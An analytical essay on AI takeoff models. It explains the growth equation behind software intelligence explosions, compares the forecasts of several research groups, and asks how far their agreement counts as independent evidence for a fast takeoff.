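# Whether agreement among AI takeoff models is independent evidence for fast takeoff

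## What takeoff models calculate

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that can do the work of human AI researchers to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *takeoff interval* is the time this transition takes. A takeoff model estimates the interval using a small set of equations, whose parameters its builders take from data or from their own judgment. The estimate matters because society would have to do much of its adapting during the interval, and it could pass laws and correct mistakes in ten years that it could not in ten months.

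In 1965, before takeoff models existed, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he named the result an "intelligence explosion". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good's argument has a repeating step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes one AI building a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the last.

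To measure how long takeoff lasts, a modeller has to choose where it starts and ends. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses only two thresholds on a scale of AI capability, 0.50 for human-level general AI and 0.80 for superintelligence. It records when the capability curve first crosses each threshold, and the takeoff interval is the time between the two crossings.

Other modellers use more substantive milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an Automated Coder can replace a project's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher makes all its human researchers obsolete. In the same model, a superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence by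 comparison with large organisations of people instead of individuals. Two models with the same curve could therefore give different intervals, so an interval means little unless its milestones are stated.

A takeoff forecast also differs from a *timelines* forecast, which estimates when the starting milestone will arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes only a timelines forecast. Someone can expect automated research soon and a slow takeoff after it, or the reverse.

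### The feedback loop

Every takeoff model rests on the same loop, in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate its possible scale. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens of AI output. That output would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as present systems do.

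AI already does part of the work in this loop. Anthropic reports that AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026, under only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judged that the resulting productivity gains were still too small to set off an explosion, but were probably approaching that level.

Most takeoff models focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind an AI system. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Modellers therefore often hold the amount of hardware fixed and ask whether software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. If they could, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

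Discoveries also get harder, which has the opposite effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two effects with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Papers make the AI need less computing power, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, and the first two papers double efficiency.

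Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the work grows faster than the workforce.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the next batch in a little over a month. The doublings keep getting faster, and mathematically, infinitely many of them fit into the first eight months. Because the workforce doubles each time, doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slow down if each takes more than twice as many.

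### The growth equation

Behind the toy model stands an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Economists call it *semi-endogenous*: growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which the model takes as given. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of technology. In takeoff models it usually means software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power yields. dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is research effort, which for most of history has meant the number of researchers. Some versions add a constant for how productive each researcher is.

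The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra parallel effort raises the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, an effect called "fishing out".

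Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The growth rate rises with research effort and falls as technology advances. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, so steady growth requires a growing workforce. If research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, technology's growth rate approaches λ/β times that rate.

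The ratio λ/β is the *returns to software research*, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If doubling the input doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Researchers estimate r from the past growth of AI software and of the field that produced it.

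Full automation makes E depend on software. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling running efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so E equals kA for some constant k. Gains in capability are harder to model this way, because they produce better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues still keep E proportional to A by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

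Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and, after dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

After full automation, whether progress speeds up depends on the sign of λ−β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, although A keeps rising. Progress therefore accelerates exactly when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

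### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of software progress. The table compares their case with two others that start from the same doubling time, one with λ−β at zero and one with it at −0.39.

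| λ−β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Nine doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 17 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 3.4 years |
| −0.39 | 4.5 months | 5.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 | about 12.5 years |

After nine doublings, software is about 500 times as efficient. In the top row, progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

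The numbers are better read as arithmetic than as a forecast. Both Ord and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, keep λ at or below 1, because crowding can waste effort but should not multiply it. The value of 1.40, an average of estimates from three fields of AI, exceeds that limit.

The number of doublings needed to reach superintelligence also matters more in some rows than in others. If it takes twelve doublings instead of nine, the extra three add about a month in the top row and about seventeen years in the bottom row. The top row's total never exceeds 19 months, however many doublings are added, because the terms shrink so quickly. A modeller who starts from today's pace and whose parameters put r well above 1 will therefore get a short interval almost regardless of how many doublings superintelligence takes.

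Such a curve is hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modellers expect the equation to stop fitting before then, and r must in any case fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

An r below 1 does not guarantee a slow takeoff either. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 but the first doubling after full automation takes only a month, because so many automated researchers have just joined the effort. Each later doubling takes longer (41, 55, 74 and then 100 days), but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If superintelligence were only five doublings away, that would be a fast takeoff without an explosion. The time to superintelligence depends on the starting pace and the number of doublings needed, as well as on r.

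The letter r stands for different quantities in different papers. In Ord's paper it is the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1 under either definition, but their values can differ considerably. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. In the worked example both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1. Tadepalli splits the ratio in two, with one r for efficiency and another for the range of research tasks that AI can do, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion.

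### Who builds the models

A few organisations do most of this work. Forethought studies the software loop and how far it could run. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, work on the *AI Futures Model*. Its main driver after full automation is "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and algorithms, built *GATE* (2025), which combines a compute-based account of AI development with automation and semi-endogenous growth across the economy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and other modellers build on those measurements. Tadepalli and Chan are both at GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance. Academic economists also contribute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence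 Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu, of MIT and Yale, used data on four leading AI labs to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power.

These groups read one another's work closely. Tadepalli observes that the earlier takeoff papers, including those by Eth and Davidson and by the AI Futures Project, all used a Jones-style benchmark model. If several of their models produce a short takeoff interval, that could be several pieces of evidence for a fast takeoff or one piece repeated, depending on how the models came to agree.

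## How far the models agree

A common summary of takeoff modelling is that most models give an interval of less than a decade, and often less than two years. That summary mixes model outputs, judgements and conditional results. With Lifland's parameters, the *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year. This is a *model output*, the share of simulated futures in which that happened. Lifland then raised the chance to 30% to allow for factors that the model omits, so the 30% is his *judgement*. A *conditional result* holds only if some stated assumption is true, such as that nothing except diminishing returns slows research down. People often quote all three as what "the models" predict, but two judgements can match without a calculation having produced either.

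### The headline figures

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, while at the funder Open Philanthropy. It measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson gave about a 60% chance that this would take less than five years, and about a 15% chance that it would take less than one. He guessed separately that, unless people chose to go slower, getting from there to superintelligence would probably take under a year, mainly because so much AI labour would by then be working on AI. The AI Futures Project points out that Davidson does not claim to have designed the model to handle this later period well, so the under-a-year figure is best treated as his judgement.

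*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over all coding. For the accompanying numerical forecast, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened those times according to how much they expected AI to speed up the work. They combined the estimates, most of which were their own, in a simulation. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the forecast helped the team space out the scenario's milestones but otherwise served mainly to explain their reasoning.

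Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. It calculates how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year, and has no superintelligence milestone. Davidson and Houlden put the probability at about 60% that more than three years of progress would fit, and about 20% that more than ten would. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden keep computing power constant in every simulation, which they call conservative, and they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

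The last three publications are from autumn 2026. Chan and colleagues find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at the 1.2 to 1.9 that past data suggest and no other bottleneck emerged. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over research tasks gradually, and 49% of simulations produce an explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also reports the result of a toy model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

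| Authors | Model and date | From | To | Headline figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI 2027 takeoff forecast, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Output, mostly from judged inputs |
| Davidson and Houlden, at Forethought | Software explosion model, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | No fixed endpoint | Over 3 years of progress in 1 year: about 60%. Over 10 years: about 20% | Output, with constant computing power |
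| AI Futures Project | AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 26%, or 30% after adjustment. Under 3 years: 43%, or 60% after adjustment | Output, then judgement |
| Chan and colleagues | Growth-equation estimate, September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Tenfold pace of progress | About 1.5 years | Conditional result |
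| Tadepalli | Task automation model, October 2026 | Partial automation | Self-sustaining acceleration | 49% of simulations | Output, with no interval |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Model revision, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028: 35–65% | Judgement |
| Davidson | Toy model, reported November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Conditional result |

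Two well-known models are missing from the table because they give no interval to superintelligence, so neither is evidence for or against a short one. *GATE*, with its median parameters, estimates that AI will become able to do all cognitive work in 2034. The model continues past that date, but it measures takeoff by economic output, as Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Thomas Kwa's 2026 timelines model for METR gives more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. It leaves out superhuman research taste, and Kwa notes that if such taste made AI development vastly more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his curves suggest.

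Several rows of the table do not give a time to superintelligence either. Chan and colleagues' endpoint is a speed of progress, and AI could become superintelligent well before or well after progress reached that speed. Tadepalli estimates whether progress would accelerate but not how long anything would take. That leaves four figures for the time to superintelligence: Davidson's 2023 guess, the AI 2027 forecast, the AI Futures Model and Davidson's toy model.

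### Testing the claim

Of those four figures, the three single numbers are all about a year or less. The fourth, from the AI Futures Model, is a distribution with a long tail of slow takeoffs. Lifland told AXRP that his median from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about two years and his 80th percentile was about ten, or perhaps a bit more, which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of a takeoff lasting a decade or longer. His model assigns slow takeoffs a higher probability than he does. The AI Futures Project thinks the model makes takeoffs of under ten years too unlikely, because it leaves out how AI would help design and make chips and expand the economy. "Under a decade" therefore fairly describes forecasters' central estimates, but it isn't an upper limit.

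Support for the second half of the claim, "often under two years", depends heavily on which kind of figure is used. With Lifland's parameters, 43% of the AI Futures Model's simulations reach superintelligence within three years, so the median interval is longer than three years. The median drops to about two years only after Lifland's adjustments. The other short figures are Davidson's personal guess, a toy calculation that assumes a software explosion, and the AI 2027 forecast, which the AI Futures Project replaced eight months later with a slower model.

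Lifland adjusted toward faster takeoffs mainly because the model left out effects on hardware and the wider economy, and because he expected companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs less computing power. He also thought unknown mistakes in the model probably made its takeoffs too fast, but gave that less weight. Kokotajlo, using his own parameters, also moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

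Halstead joined Lifland and Kokotajlo as a forecaster in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). For each simulation, he drew a maximum time from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts (two years, five years, ten years or no limit) to allow for faster chip production. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case some research steps have to happen one after another.

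These adjustments may well be right. AI that can automate research could probably also help build chips, and a model without that effect will produce some takeoffs that are too slow. But anyone who cites a two-year median is relying on both the equations and the forecasters' arguments about what the equations leave out.

A different error is to read takeoff speed from a chart of median forecast dates, which makes intervals look longer than forecasters believe. In the same interview, Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for the Automated Coder and about 2036 for superintelligence. Those dates are four years apart, but his median for the interval is two years. The two figures are consistent because his distributions have long tails. Suppose the starting date is equally likely to be 2028, 2032 or 2045, and the interval, independently, is equally likely to be one, two or ten years. The median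 of the nine possible end dates is 2038, six years after the median starting date, although the median interval is only two years.

The models also measure from different milestones, which can make two figures look further apart or closer together than they are. An Automated Coder still leaves people to choose the research directions, whereas Davidson's 2023 estimate starts from AI that can do every cognitive task. Lifland's median from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts is about 1.25 years, so his two years and Davidson's "under a year" could describe much the same future. The two figures of about a year look closer than they are, because one starts from a superhuman coder and the other from the AI of November 2026. The second therefore implies a faster takeoff once research is automated. Cotra adds that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to use less demanding definitions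 of it. Such a definition moves their starting point earlier and lengthens the takeoff they appear to predict.

### Agreement that a fast takeoff is possible

Some of the modellers have compared their results with the AI 2027 forecast, which avoids part of the problem with milestones. By definition, that forecast gives a 50% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as its median. The AI Futures Project calculated that its December 2025 model gives 38%, and Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation for their model gave about 20%. The starting points are similar, since Davidson and Houlden consider their automated researchers closest to AI 2027's superhuman coder. Part of the gap probably comes from computing power, which grows in the AI Futures Model but stays constant in Davidson and Houlden's.

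All three models imply a substantial chance of a one-year takeoff, but the highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest. The difference matters a great deal for judging whether such a takeoff is the most likely outcome, but it may hardly matter to a government deciding whether to prepare for one, because a one-in-five chance of something so disruptive is enough to justify planning.

Forethought's results also translate, very roughly, into a time to superintelligence. Effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, and six years at that rate would multiply it by a million. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this increase would produce a thousand times as many AI researchers, thinking four times as fast, with a lead over the top human expert about three times the top expert's lead over a median one.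 That lead is larger than the twofold one in the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, although the definition covers far more than research.

Forethought puts the chance of making three years of progress within one year at 60%, and ten years at 20%. If reaching superintelligence takes about six years of progress, the chance of reaching it within a year lies between those figures. The AI Futures Model's 26% falls inside that range, so the two models are compatible. But the range is so wide that almost any forecast between sceptical and confident would fit it.

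Some researchers doubt that a software explosion would get far. Forethought reports that Barnett and Erdil, who co-wrote *GATE*, are sceptical that one would continue beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated the research. Neither objection comes with an interval for the table, so a survey of headline intervals alone will miss both and make the field look more united than it is.

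### The spread within each model

Modellers use very wide ranges for their inputs. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation initially speeds up software research by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They place the ultimate limits of software between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the level at full automation. They use a log-uniform distribution within each range, so a speed-up of 2 to 4 times, for example, is as likely as one of 4 to 8 times.

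Davidson and Houlden's statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after automation follows directly from the range they chose for r, because a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 puts about 58% of the probability above 1.

The starting speed-up matters just as much for their headline figure. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress. If research stayed at its new pace, an initial speed-up of six or more would be enough. Under their range of initial speed-ups, the probability of that is about 60%, compared with 57% in the full simulation. The headline result therefore doesn't require an explosion, since it could come from a single jump in research speed when AI takes over, followed by steady progress.

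Davidson and Houlden think ten years of AI progress could fit into one only if returns stay favourable for a long time and the limits of software are more than ten orders of magnitude away. They consider thirty years in one out of reach without a radically new approach to AI. They present their forecast as a middle position between people who reject an intelligence explosion and those who expect an enormous one.

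The AI Futures Project describes a similarly broad set of outcomes. In some of its simulations, superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within months. In others, the explosion fizzles out, and superintelligence arrives only after companies add more computing power. The project also tests whether improvements in research taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come sooner than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one.

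Tadepalli's ranges also extend well above and below the threshold. He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency condition for an explosion is usually harder to meet than the capability condition. No explosion happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading his overall 49% as a probability. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and in his view the data are too noisy to support a precise figure.

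| Model | Condition for acceleration | Share of simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | r above 1 just after full automation | About 60% |
| Tadepalli | Returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability | 49% |
| AI Futures Project | Doublings get faster from research taste alone | 38% |

The three percentages estimate different quantities because their conditions differ, but all are fairly close to 50%. Modellers will get a figure near 50% whenever their best estimate is near the threshold and their uncertainty extends well beyond it in both directions. The similar percentages therefore reflect how much uncertainty the data leave, and they give no particular support to a fast takeoff.

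Chan and colleagues' estimate of a year and a half looks more definite because they calculate it only for returns (r) above 1. They describe the uncertainty in r as substantial, and if r is below 1, the pace after automation would never rise tenfold. Their estimate therefore covers only how quickly progress would accelerate if it did accelerate.

In the AI Futures Model, 43% of simulations reach superintelligence within three years, but research taste alone makes the doublings faster in only 38%. Some takeoffs are therefore fast without crossing that threshold, and growing computing power and better coding account for some of these. Growing computing power also makes the distribution of takeoff speeds less extreme than in the AI 2027 forecast, where takeoffs tended to be either very fast or very slow.

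### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures team revised its forecasts several times in 2026, in different directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They calculated that at that rate the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, closer to a year and a half than a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This made the forecast start of takeoff earlier but need not affect its length. In August the team changed its forecast of the length by including the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

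The November revision went sharply in the other direction. METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The headline figures are again dates, but they suggest a short first stage, since the forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year.

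An earlier start may also mean a shorter takeoff. In the December 2025 model, doublings shortened at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of this link exists because the modellers made simulations with fast improvement in coding tend to have fast improvement in research taste too. Kokotajlo was not sure that the link is real. He argued that if automation came later, companies would have far more computing power ready for it, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

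Less than three months before November, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by that month. If METR's estimate is right, the model's wide ranges were still too narrow for a quantity only a few months ahead, and takeoff is further off and harder to observe. Davidson and Houlden expect a similar fault in their own model, which underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions because it assumes smooth trends and leaves out both a sudden new approach to AI and a stall soon after automation.

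## When agreement between models counts as evidence

Suppose five takeoff models all predict a short takeoff. They may agree because takeoff will be short and each model captures enough of the process to show it, or because the five modellers made the same mistake. The more likely a shared mistake is, the weaker the agreement is as evidence. Statisticians and philosophers of science have worked out most of this reasoning on other subjects, from expert forecasting to population biology. The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates for real takeoff models.

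### Conditional independence

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on whether the errors behind it are related. Two good thermometers in the same room show nearly the same number because both respond to the temperature, so their agreement is no reason to doubt them. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if both came from a factory that had printed its scales two degrees too high, because they would then share the same error.

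Statisticians call the property that good evidence needs *conditional independence*. Two sources are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, an error in one gives no information about an error in the other. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, define independent methods in this way. Given that a result holds, or given that it does not, one method's chance of reaching the right conclusion is the same whether or not the other methods reach it. For two models with results M₁ and M₂, the condition is

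P(M₁ and M₂ | truth) = P(M₁ | truth) × P(M₂ | truth)

and it must hold both if takeoff will be fast and if it will be slow.

Sources can meet this condition and still have correlated results. Suppose that takeoff will be either fast or slow, and that someone who has not yet looked at any model gives "fast" a 20% chance. Each model has a 75% chance of coming out fast if takeoff will be fast, and a 25% chance if it will be slow. The first model then has a 35% chance of coming out fast. If it does, a fast takeoff becomes more likely, which raises the next model's chance of coming out fast to 46%, even though the models' errors are unrelated.

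Good models would produce correlated results, so correlation among the results of takeoff models is not a flaw. A critic has to show that the models' errors are correlated, and in particular that the models would tend to predict fast takeoff together in a world where takeoff is slow.

### Five models that agree

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the example, a fast result has a probability of 75% if takeoff will be fast and 25% if it won't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. One fast result therefore raises the probability of fast takeoff from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 43% (odds of 3 to 4).

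A ratio of 3 to 1 describes how well a model's results track the truth. This differs from the model's stated probability, since a model can print "75% chance of fast takeoff" without tracking anything. Forecasters can work out the ratio for a weather model from its past forecasts, but nobody can do this for a takeoff model because no takeoff has happened yet.

If the errors of all five models are independent, their likelihood ratios of 3 multiply to 3⁵, or 243, and the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 20% to about 98%. If four of the models are copies of the fifth, their results follow from the fifth's and add no evidence, so the joint ratio stays at 3 and the probability rises only to 43%.

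Unanimity among the five models is itself evidence of copying, because independent models of this quality often disagree. Five independent models would all come out fast only 24% of the time even if takeoff were going to be fast, and about 5% of the time overall. Five copies would all come out fast 35% of the time overall. For someone who initially thought independence and copying equally likely, a unanimous fast result therefore raises the probability of copying from 50% to 88%. The probability of a fast takeoff is then about 50%, lower than the roughly 71% that weighting the two cases equally would give.

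Existing takeoff models differ too much in their results to be copies of one another, but they could still share a large error.

### The effective number of models

Most sets of models are neither fully independent nor copies of one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they compared a decision-maker who consults equally correlated experts with one who consults independent experts, and calculated how many independent experts would give both the same error.

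The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose n models each estimate the takeoff interval. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of every pair of models have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the sum of the errors has n variance terms, each equal to s², and n(n−1) covariance terms, each equal to ρs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s² · (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

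The average of m independent models would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

This m is the *effective number of models*. It equals n when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1 it equals 1 however many models there are. For any ρ in between, m rises with n but never exceeds 1/ρ.

The ceiling exists because part of each model's error, accounting for a share ρ of the variance, is common to all the models. Averaging cancels the errors specific to each model, but the common part remains however many models are averaged.

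| Number of models | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.45 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 4.17 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.22 | 1.25 |

With ρ at 0.45, the five models count as about 1.8 independent models. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the models all give the same estimate, their joint likelihood ratio is one model's ratio raised to the power m, the effective number of models. This gives 3^1.79, or about 7.1, which raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to about 64%. A sixth model with the same correlation would add only 0.06 to the effective number, and adding an unlimited number of such models would raise the probability to only about 74%. Adding one source with the same 3-to-1 likelihood ratio but fully independent errors would instead raise it from 64% to 84%.

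Clemen and Winkler themselves called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically. They described the information that one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

In practice, ρ is hard to estimate because it is the correlation between the takeoff models' errors, which nobody can observe. The spread of the results does not reveal it either, because the models could agree because they are accurate or because they share a mistake. Borrowing a value from another subject is not safe, since *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports large differences between fields in how much experts agree. An estimate has to come from examining how the modellers built their models.

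The same ρ can also describe different kinds of dependence. In the earlier example, where the five models were equally likely to be independent or copies, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a 61% chance of a fast takeoff, but the exact answer was 50%. The formula suits errors that build up from many small causes, some shared and some not. It overstates the evidence from agreement when a single mistake could affect every model.

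### The shared-flaw ceiling

Suppose that if takeoff will be slow, there is a 20% chance that a flaw common to all the models, such as a missing bottleneck, makes them all predict a fast takeoff. Then the probability of unanimous fast results in a slow world is at least 20%, and adding models cannot lower it, because the new models have the flaw too. Since the probability of unanimous fast results in a fast world is at most 100%, the joint likelihood ratio is at most 100/20, or 5. If the prior probability of a fast takeoff is 20%, no number of agreeing models can raise it above 56%.

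The table below compares this case with the others. In the shared-flaw column, every model predicts fast takeoff if takeoff will be fast. If takeoff will be slow and there is no shared flaw, each model still has a one-in-six chance of predicting fast takeoff through its own error. These values keep each model's individual ratio at 3 to 1, as in the other columns.

| Models that come out fast | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.45 | 20% chance of a shared flaw | Copies |
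|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 53% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 59% | 55% | 43% |
| 5 | 98% | 64% | 56% | 43% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 56% | 43% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | 74% | 56% | 43% |

If the models might share a flaw, nearly all the evidence from their agreement comes from the second and third models. These make it unlikely that the first predicted a fast takeoff because of an error of its own. After that, the only serious explanation for the agreement other than a fast takeoff is the shared flaw, and another model with the same flaw cannot help rule it out.

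If the chance of such a flaw is f, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f. To go from 20% to 90% on agreement alone, a person would need a ratio of at least 36, and so would have to put the chance of a shared flaw below 3%, even though nobody has tested the models' equations on a takeoff.

Modellers use wide input ranges to test what happens if r is high or low. But if the equation that contains r is wrong, every simulation is wrong in the same way.

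The direction of the flaw matters too. Some known omissions, such as AI's help in making chips, make the modelled takeoffs slower. If all the models' shared flaws had this effect, agreement on a fast takeoff would be stronger evidence, because the models would have predicted it despite those flaws. The ceiling depends only on flaws that make takeoff look faster than it would be.

### Levins and his critics

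Philosophers discuss the same problem as *robustness analysis*, the practice of checking whether a result still holds when a model's assumptions change. The debate began in biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that a faithful model of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations, with some parameters that would take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and they cannot always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

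Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. He called a result a robust theorem if all the models led to something similar, and he concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two separate habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third with simple genetics, which the other two ignored.

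Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement that is closer to the worry about takeoff models. The standard equation for population growth implies that populations with a high natural growth rate are smaller on average. The biologist Leigh found the same result in a quite different model, with many predators and prey and no fixed limit on population size. Levins traced the agreement to an unintended feature of the equations in both models, where a high growth rate speeds up the crash of an overgrown population as well as the recovery of a small one. Adding a term for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result.

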